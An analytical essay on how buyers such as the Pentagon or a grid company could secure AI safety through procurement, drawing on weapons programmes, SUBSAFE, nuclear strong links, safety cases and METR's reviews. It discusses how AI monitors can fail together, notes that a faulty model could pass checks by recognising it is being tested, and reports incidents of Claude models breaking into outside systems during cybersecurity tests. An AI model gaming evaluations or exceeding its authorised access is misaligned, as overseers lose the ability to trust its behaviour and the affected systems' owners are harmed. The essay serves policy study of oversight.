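The savings estimates are rough because Bell had to assume that costs would have grown by 5.8% a year without competition. If he had assumed 2.9%, which his data also allowed, only the Sergeant York's competition would have paid for itself. He thought competition controlled costs best when bidders had to offer firm prices for later production. Fixed prices covered 45% of the planned Sergeant York purchase but only 6.5% of the planned M1 purchase.

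The Sergeant York had by far the best result, and the Pentagon cancelled it two years later. Bell was measuring cost, so his study isn't wrong, but the case shows that a low price is poor evidence that a weapon works. Some of the saving may also have come from losses that Ford absorbed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) reported that Weinberger had apparently done the company a favour by cancelling a contract on which it was losing money.

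### Famous successes and famous failures

Critics are largely right that the F-16 and the A-10, which supporters of competition cite, are a selected sample. Packard asked Congress to fund 12 prototype projects in 1971 and got money for two, one of them the Lightweight Fighter, so nobody knows how the other ten would have turned out. The critics' own examples, the Sergeant York and SBIRS, are also selected, since people remember them because they went badly.

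Bell's 41 programmes are a fairer sample, and they suggest that competition has a modest cost advantage. They do not show whether the competing companies built safer or more effective weapons. They also don't isolate the effect of letting the seller choose the design, because contractors may also have chosen the design in programmes without competing prototypes.

The longer history of procurement reform is less encouraging. Fox (2011), in *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009*, listed more than two dozen major studies of how the Pentagon buys weapons, most of which reached similar conclusions. After all the reforms, major programmes still took more than 15 years to deliver less than planned, often at two or three times the original cost. Fox blamed the incentives of officials and companies, which changing the type of specification does not remove. Fredrickson is more hopeful, accepting that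 few of Packard's reforms lasted but arguing that the reforms survived long enough to produce a generation of good aircraft.

The record somewhat supports the case for competing designs, mainly by showing that companies free to choose their own designs can build things the government would not have thought to ask for, though it does not show that they usually will.

### Failures that people could see

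Another objection is that these weapons' failures were easy to see. Anyone watching can tell when a gun cannot find a helicopter, whereas an AI model may behave well in every test and fail later on a request nobody thought to try. Supporters can reply that the Sergeant York's worst problems were not obvious from its contract either, since it met most of the specifications. Independent testers exposed them by simulating a battle. An AI buyer who designed none of a system can likewise hire people to attack it under realistic conditions.

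The Army had bad news about the Sergeant York years before the gun's first realistic trials. GAO told Congress that a test begun in November 1981 had shown that Ford had not fixed the faults from the competition as required. The Army approved production the following May, arguing that if it delayed, it would lose the favourable prices in Ford's contract. After the realistic trials three years later, Jack Krings, the Pentagon's testing director, said the gun was "not operationally effective", according to Time.

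AI buyers would face the same temptation to go ahead, and the failures would be harder to see. To rely on competition for safety, they would need tests that can find rare or hidden faults, and someone with the authority to stop the purchase when the tests find one. Congress created Krings's office in 1983 as an independent watchdog and required its report before full production of a major weapon could begin.

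## The case for government-specified safety mechanisms

Buyers who doubt that their tests will find every rare fault can require particular protections and leave the rest of the design to the seller. The Army did this when two companies built tanks around armour developed by its own scientists. The US government has gone much further with submarines and nuclear weapons, where it decided that a good result in final testing was not enough.

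### What a contractor cuts

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), an economics paper by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why a seller might skimp on safety, using private prisons as its main example. A company that runs a prison for a fixed fee keeps any money it saves by hiring less experienced guards. The prison may become more violent as a result, but other people bear most of the harm, and no contract can describe a good guard precisely enough to prevent this.

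Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a contractor puts effort e into cutting costs. The effort costs e and saves 4√e, but it also lowers quality by an amount worth 2√e, in ways the contract does not cover. The contractor maximises 4√e − e, so it increases its effort until a little more would save no more than it costs. This happens when 2/√e = 1, or e = 4. The net benefit to society also includes the lost quality, so it is 4√e − 2√e − e, or 2√e − e, which is largest when 1/√e = 1, or e = 1.

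| | e = 1 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs saved | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of the effort | 1 | 4 |
| Contractor's gain | 3 | 4 |
| Quality lost | 2 | 4 |
| Net gain to society | 1 | 0 |

If the buyer could describe the extra cuts and forbid them, it would have to pay the contractor 1 more but would avoid a quality loss worth 2.

An AI developer can make similar savings. It could use a cheaper model to monitor for misuse, or have fewer people review what the monitor flags, and a customer might not notice for years. A contract that describes the monitor in enough detail rules out some of these cuts.

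Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's paper only partly supports this idea. They compared contractors with government employees, not different kinds of specification, and they thought the case for private contractors was strong in weapons production. In their full model, contractors also have more reason than employees to look for improvements, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI.

### The submarine safety programme

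USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed and let in seawater, which short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system apparently froze and blocked the pipes.

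The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul, the shipyard checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. It found that 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. This looks like the kind of cut in quality that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny described, but the Navy owned the shipyard, so government employees with a deadline can cut corners too.

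The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after Thresher sank and issued the certification rules that December. It still did not know exactly why the submarine had sunk. AI buyers also have to choose protections without fully understanding how the product might fail.

SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it return to the surface. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Official books define which parts of each submarine SUBSAFE covers, and the Navy regulates their design, materials, fabrication and testing through its contracts.

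The Navy also requires "objective quality evidence", such as weld records and pressure-test results, signed by the person who did the work. Sullivan testified that the Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, however skilled the workers or good their work. Independent reviewers check the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later works on a certified system has to document the job and show that the system is back in its certified condition. Under such a rule, Chrysler could not have changed parts of the early M1 without telling the Army.

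Authority over a submarine is divided among three offices. Engineers in one office set the technical requirements and decide whether to allow exceptions. A programme manager manages cost and schedule, and a safety office audits the organisations that do the work. A programme manager worried about a delay therefore cannot waive a requirement on their own.

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. From then until October 2003 it lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE. This comparison makes the improvement look a little too large, because losses had already become rarer. The Navy lost three submarines, including Thresher, between the end of the Second World War and 1963, or one every six years. At that rate it would still have lost six or seven more by 2003. Training and technology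 also improved over the same period, so SUBSAFE probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The programme also deteriorated for a while. After a series of incidents in the mid-1980s, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. Sullivan helped run SUBSAFE and had reason to present it well, so this part of the testimony is more believable.

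### Strong links and weak links

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Neither exploded, but Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch in one of them had prevented a disaster. Early designers had assumed that some kinds of damage, such as a short circuit, would just make a bomb useless, but they learned that damage could also make it more dangerous.

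The government later adopted numerical limits, which NTI's *Risky Business* calls the Walske criteria after the nuclear expert Carl Walske. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives the current ones:

- In normal conditions, before anyone enables and arms the weapon, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it must be no more than one in a million.
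- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

These are performance requirements, but nobody could check them by testing alone. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a million trials, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure. The designers therefore rely on an arrangement they can analyse part by part.

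Nuclear weapon designers put the components needed for a detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. The signals that fire the weapon can pass only through gateways called strong links. Each strong link opens in response to one complicated pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning or a damaged wire is very unlikely to produce, and locks if it receives any other pattern. One needs a code that a person must enter and the weapon cannot store. Another typically opens only when sensors detect that the weapon is following its expected flight path.

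A hot enough fire would destroy the barrier and the strong links. The weapon therefore also contains weak links, which are parts it needs to detonate but which fail at a lower temperature or under a weaker shock. Their failure disables the weapon before the barrier fails.

The numerical limits do not require this design, but other rules require each firing set to have two independent strong links. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* reports that the Energy Department accepts two largely independent safety subsystems as enough for one in a million, and three for one in a billion. Two subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents would both fail once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), provided their failures are independent. If a single event defeated both in one accident in 100,000, the risk would be at least ten times the limit.

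Weaver reports in *One in a Million Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authorisation, despite many accidents and close calls. Some of that record is luck, since the bombs at Goldsboro did not have the modern design. The precedent is also imperfect for a buyer, because a government agency is responsible for designing the whole weapon. Even so, the government accepts trade-offs, and some warheads do without an explosive that is less sensitive to shock because it is heavier and bulkier.

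### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of revising the directive so quickly. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer text may have replaced some of the 2023 requirements.

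The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. Operators need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The weapon must be protected against tampering, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources. After any change to the weapon, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.

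The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Most of these rules require a function and leave the design to the contractor. For example, the Pentagon requires an off-switch but doesn't specify how to build one. This is weaker control than specifying the two strong links in a nuclear weapon, but it is easier to apply to products that differ widely.

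The senior review has several exceptions. It does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks, for example, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in an urgent case. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, records a newer requirement to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Until it does, a language model that helps to choose targets may not be subject to the rules that apply to the drone carrying out the attack.

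The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stricter rules in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, a fallback to manual control, monitoring data for the operators, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### What an AI contract could specify now

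Buyers could already write requirements like these for many AI systems, including the grid company's control-room assistant:

| Mechanism | What the contract could require | How the buyer could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | A record of every request, answer and action, which neither the model nor the seller can alter | Run a scripted session and compare the log with it | The log may not explain why the model acted |
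| Shut-off | A switch outside the model that cuts its access within a set time | Use it repeatedly in the middle of tasks | The system may do harm before anyone reacts |
| Separate monitoring | A monitor that runs apart from the model and can block its actions | Attack the system, and switch the monitor off to see what happens | The monitor may miss a new kind of misuse |
| Permission limits | A list of allowed actions, some of which need a person's approval | Instruct the model to break the rules | The model may give bad advice within the rules |

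Permission limits have the best evidence behind them. In the simulated Greek power grid, ordinary software enforced such limits every time.

A buyer could also borrow two ideas from nuclear weapons. The first is that the code for a human decision must come from outside the weapon. Similarly, an AI system should have no access to the password or key that approves its own actions, because it might use a key it can read. The second is the weak link. In an AI version, the system's permission to act could expire every few seconds unless the monitor renews it, so that the system also stops if the monitor crashes.

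A disabled nuclear weapon is safe, but a control room that loses its AI assistant during an emergency may be in more danger. A contract that requires an automatic shut-off therefore also has to require a manual way of doing the assistant's work, and operators who have practised it.

The contract must also settle who can shut off or change the system. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but it also prevents a seller from cutting off a customer for misuse. The requirement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its own filters.

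Monitoring is hard to rely on, even though a contract can easily require it. Two monitors built on similar models, or trained on similar data, may both miss the same attack, so the buyer cannot multiply their failure rates as nuclear engineers do for independent links. A contract could ask for monitors of different kinds, such as one AI model and one set of fixed rules, but no one could honestly claim that the combination would fail only once in a million times.

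Logging has a similar limit. The Senate draft calls for records of the logic behind each target. A system can store the data it used and any reasoning the model generated, but these records may not show how the model actually reached its output.

The buyer cannot yet specify the inside of the model in a comparable way. The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour towards given objectives. The requirement is reasonable, but engineers can't turn it into a drawing or a parts list, and no known part of a model's weights does the job of a strong link.

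The case for specified mechanisms is strongest for AI systems that act through other equipment, because ordinary software can stand between the model and the equipment. The case is much weaker when the output itself is dangerous, as when a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. A permission list can't prevent that, and a filter can only make it less likely.

### Old rules and too few engineers

A government that writes a design into its contracts may keep buying it after better ones exist. The Navy avoided this problem with SUBSAFE by changing the rules 37 times in the first 11 years. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and did not revise it for more than ten years, until 2023. Pentagon directives need a review only once a decade, according to a War on the Rocks article by someone who worked on the revision. The annual review that Trump ordered is a clear improvement, but it is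 still slow compared with how often developers release models.

The buyer can reduce the risk by fixing what a mechanism must do and keeping the technical details in an annex that it updates. However, the seller can charge for each change after the contract is awarded, and the XM1 programme showed how weak the buyer's bargaining position is once its only other supplier has gone.

The shortage of experts is a harder problem. SUBSAFE depends on Navy engineers with formal authority over particular technical subjects, and on a Navy office that supervises each contractor. The White House memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit AI specialists and to set up a reserve of experts from outside government, which suggests that agencies have too few. Many outside experts presumably work, or want to work, for the companies that sell the models.

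The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

These shortages are a good reason to start with simple mechanisms. An engineer who writes requirements for a permission layer or a tamper-proof log needs to understand software and the job, but not the internal workings of a neural network. Government agencies and power companies already employ such engineers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that last year's defence act also ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, which could help those engineers write their requirements.

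### Who answers for the design

A buyer that specifies a design also takes on some of the responsibility for it. George Spearin, who had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, rerouted a sewer that crossed the site as the government's plans required. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the sewer and flooded the site, partly because of a dam in a connecting sewer that the plans did not show. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them.

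Later courts limited the *Spearin* rule to design specifications, as a federal appeals court did in *Blake Construction v. United States* (1993). If an agency orders an AI developer to install a particular filter and attackers get past it, the developer could argue under *Spearin* that the agency should pay for a better one. If the agency had instead required a 99% refusal rate and let the developer choose the design, the developer would probably have to pay.

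That rule settles disputes between the buyer and the seller. When a product injures someone else, the main case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so that water pressure held it shut. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

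1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first condition requires the government to have approved the design, whoever drew it up, so a vendor's own AI design could in principle qualify. But the approval must be more than a formality. In the Court's example, an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and the manufacturer gets no protection because the government has no particular interest in which way the hatches open. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), which followed the deaths of Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, an appeals court ruled that a government rubber stamp on the company's drawings was not enough.

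Buying a commercial AI model looks a lot like ordering the stock helicopter. The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before using it, but testing how a model behaves is different from approving its design. The vendor would have a stronger argument about a permission layer that government engineers had reviewed and approved in detail. The second condition is also easier to meet for that layer, because an expert can compare the software with its specification, while it is unclear what a set of model weights would be compared with.

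The third condition gives AI developers a reason to tell the government about weaknesses they have found. It might also discourage them from looking hard for weaknesses, since it covers only dangers they know about.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled again on contractors' liability in April 2026, when *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* let a wounded soldier's negligence suit against a contractor go ahead. The contractor had hired a Taliban operative at an American base in Afghanistan, and he carried out a suicide bombing there. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, quotes the Court as writing that contractors ordinarily have a constitutional defence only against suits "precisely for accomplishing what the Federal Government requested". Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* concludes that injured people can now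 proceed by showing that what the company did differed from what the government wanted.

The reasoning in *Hencely* makes vague contracts riskier for vendors, although the case was not about a product's design. An AI company that agreed to supply a model "for lawful operational use" would struggle to show that the government had asked for whatever feature caused the harm. Vendors may therefore start asking for more detailed specifications. This might not benefit the public. If the government approves a bad design in detail, an injured person may have nobody to sue, because *Boyle* would protect the company and the government is generally immune from claims over such policy choices. Congress could change these rules, and some pending AI bills would do so in part.

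No court appears to have decided whether a training method or a set of weights can count as a reasonably precise specification, or whether acceptance tests can count as approval of an AI model's design. Appeals courts disagree about whether *Boyle* covers civilian products. One extended it to an ambulance in *Carley v. Wheeled Coach* (1993), while another limited it to military equipment in *Nielsen v. George Diamond Vogel Paint* (1990). A private electricity company could not give its AI vendor this protection, however detailed its specification, because the defence exists to protect federal government decisions.

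## The case for requiring evidence and access instead of a design

A buyer can leave the whole design to the developer but refuse to buy the system until the developer shows it is safe enough for the job. The contract would require the developer to provide a safety case and to report failures after delivery. It would also let the buyer or an independent body inspect the system and the developer's records.

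A buyer needs less expertise to judge evidence than to write a specification. General Desobry could tell that the British armour was good once the British showed it to him, even though he could not have invented it. A rule that requires evidence also stays useful longer than one that requires a particular filter, because the developer has to update the safety case whenever it changes the model.

### How a safety case works

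A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking it into smaller claims that someone can check. Part of a safety case for the control-room assistant might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot switch a power line without an operator's approval | Its only route to the equipment runs through software that demands an approval key, which the model cannot read | Network diagrams, a review of the software, and records of attempts to get past it |
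| Operators will catch bad advice in time | A simulator checks each recommendation first, and operators practise with deliberately bad ones | Simulator results and records of the exercises |

The claim about approval is easier to establish than the claim about bad advice. An inspector would look for another route to the equipment, such as a maintenance connection. If there is none and the software works, the claim holds however the model behaves. The claim about bad advice depends on people, so establishing it requires exercises that resemble a real emergency.

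Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. In one part, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It makes eight numbered claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. One claim is that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller, weaker claims, rating the possibility as "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

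Several pieces of weak evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of a hidden fault. Two checks always pass a sound model, but each misses the fault half the time. If the checks are independent, a faulty model passes both a quarter of the time, so a model that passes both has a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6%, chance of being faulty. If the second check misses every fault the first one misses, it adds nothing, and the chance is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%. A faulty model could pass several checks by recognising that it is being tested and behaving well, which Anthropic lists among its report's limitations.

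The buyer also needs a safety argument that covers its own use of the system. Even a convincing case that Claude will not cause a catastrophe is little help to an electricity company that wants to know whether Claude will recommend disconnecting the wrong power line.

### The British rules

Britain extended safety cases to the offshore oil industry after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a safety case for every offshore installation, and the government agreed.

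The Ministry of Defence uses safety cases for military equipment. Its safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, describes a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The case normally has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

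A contractor therefore has to justify the safeguards it left out as well as those it included. AI buyers could usefully require the same. A developer that chose a cheaper model to monitor for misuse would then have to disclose that choice and justify the saving.

The ministry issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI from planning to retirement and applies alongside the existing safety rules, so an AI system that could hurt people still needs a safety case. It puts into practice principles the ministry published in 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. This is hard to achieve with a frontier model, since even its developer often cannot trace how it reached an answer. A contractor could perhaps satisfy the principle by documenting how the system behaves and where it fails, but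 a strict official might reasonably say that this isn't enough for some uses.

### Four bills in Congress

Among the current American bills, the one from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, comes closest to applying this approach to purchasing. They proposed it in October 2026 as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reported that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Among other things, companies would have to disclose:

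- their security policies and practices for their models
- who has access to the model weights and training
- suspected incidents affecting the technology's security, integrity or availability, and any unauthorised access, theft or sabotage
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without prompting or otherwise behaved in a worrying way.

Each company would have to certify at least once every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and material vulnerabilities and worrying model conduct within seven days.

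Those seven days start when the company discovers that the problem is material, which may be long after someone first notices it, so a company that dislikes the news has a reason to keep investigating. The rules could close this gap by requiring a short preliminary report. The threshold may also miss some important suppliers, because a developer that sells through another company's platform, as Anthropic usually did, might have no $100 million contract of its own.

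The other three bills, none of which is law, would regulate frontier developers whoever their customers are. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Main power or duty | Status in early December 2026 |
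|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

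The SAFE AI Act has the strongest inspection rules. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The bill also goes well beyond asking for evidence, because the regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), violations would carry civil penalties, and states could set stronger rules. Hashim and colleagues write that developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give developers a financial reason to find flaws in their own safety cases. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

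The FRONTIER Act began with more Republican support. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The original came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws. In August one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

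A national inspection system would help small buyers most, since they lack the Pentagon's bargaining power.

### What access has found so far

The best evidence on what access adds comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) along with an outside review by METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews for the review. Early in 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a wider trial, which METR described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

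METR's review of the August risk report is the most useful for a buyer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

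After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer with only the public report would have overestimated a safety mechanism it might be relying on.

Giving an inspector access can also reveal problems before the inspector reads anything, because the company has to assemble the records first. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others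 as serious. Anthropic had every reason to search properly the first time, but it found the fourth incident only when it had to prepare records for someone else.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This should make inspection easier, because the company will have an argument on file for each decision, but it doesn't by itself give a customer the right to read that argument.

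### When the seller picks the evidence

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in what it concludes. The worst British example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Escaping fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The safety case BAE Systems had drawn up in the preceding years was the best chance to spot the danger.

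Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work. The ministry's team had left too much of the thinking to contractors. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, endorsed the reports without reading them. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. People could easily assume the same about a chatbot that millions use every day.

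A seller can also mislead without saying anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The public version said the speed-up was less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic added there that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "About two" would have been more informative than "less than two", particularly to a reader watching for a threshold.

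Anthropic's first account of the cybersecurity incidents was also too favorable to its models. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several criticisms, including one of the letter, and reports that Amodei agreed the letter could have been handled better.

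Defenders of this approach usually reply that inspection exists because companies present evidence selectively. A safety case is only as reliable as the scrutiny it receives, so a buyer should choose some of the questions itself and ask for raw records, such as test transcripts, along with the company's summary. It could also pay a separate team to write the best argument that the system is unsafe. The ministry could have done all of this for the Nimrod, whose safety case hardly anyone read.

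### Secrets

Some of the best evidence will stay secret. In November METR published two more reviews based on much deeper access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

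METR could still publish its main conclusions, including some unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether this affected its findings, so outsiders at least know where the gaps are.

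Secrecy is a smaller problem for the Pentagon than for the public, because an official can read a developer's secrets without publishing them. The Pentagon also builds no frontier models, so the fear of helping competitors is no reason to withhold those secrets from it. But it has to settle its access before it awards the contract, or the developer may be as guarded as the XM1 bidders were. An electricity company has no cleared inspectors, so it would have to trust somebody else's conclusions.

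### Who the inspectors are

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. In October six METR staff began to get this access, with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The company had a veto over the October review but made no redactions.

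SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR had acknowledged connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

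The criticism of METR's authority seems right to me. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company hosting METR, cannot remove its supervisor. The criticism of METR's independence is also fair, though its published reviews are not flattering, and most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them know each other.

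The SAFE AI Act would provide government inspectors, who would have the necessary authority, but it would be difficult to find enough who know the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, warned that a government check on each new model is only as strong as the staff and tools of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. But it noted that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from nothing.

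Others prefer private inspectors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the original FRONTIER Act, argued for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes (quoted by Capitol Releases). Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers can pick their auditors, competition may reward the lenient ones. A buyer could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the cost to the contract.

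### After the inspector finds something

An inspector who finds a fault may not be able to get it fixed. The XM1 moved towards production in 1979 despite the verdict of the Army's own testers. Under the reporting duties in the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the Pentagon would learn of a fault, but the company would not have to repair it.

Prompt reporting would still be very useful. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these filters had not run on some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned of this from the August risk report, about four months after the gap ended. A customer with a right to be told within days could have restricted its own use of the model, or checked whether it had been relying on a filter that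 wasn't running.

The buyer can use the contract to gain more power over the supplier. It could make acceptance depend on an approved safety case, withhold part of the payment while a serious fault remains, and require a new safety case before each update. The Navy's submarine certification works in a similar way. These terms work only if the buyer can realistically refuse the system, so it needs another supplier or a way to do the job without AI.

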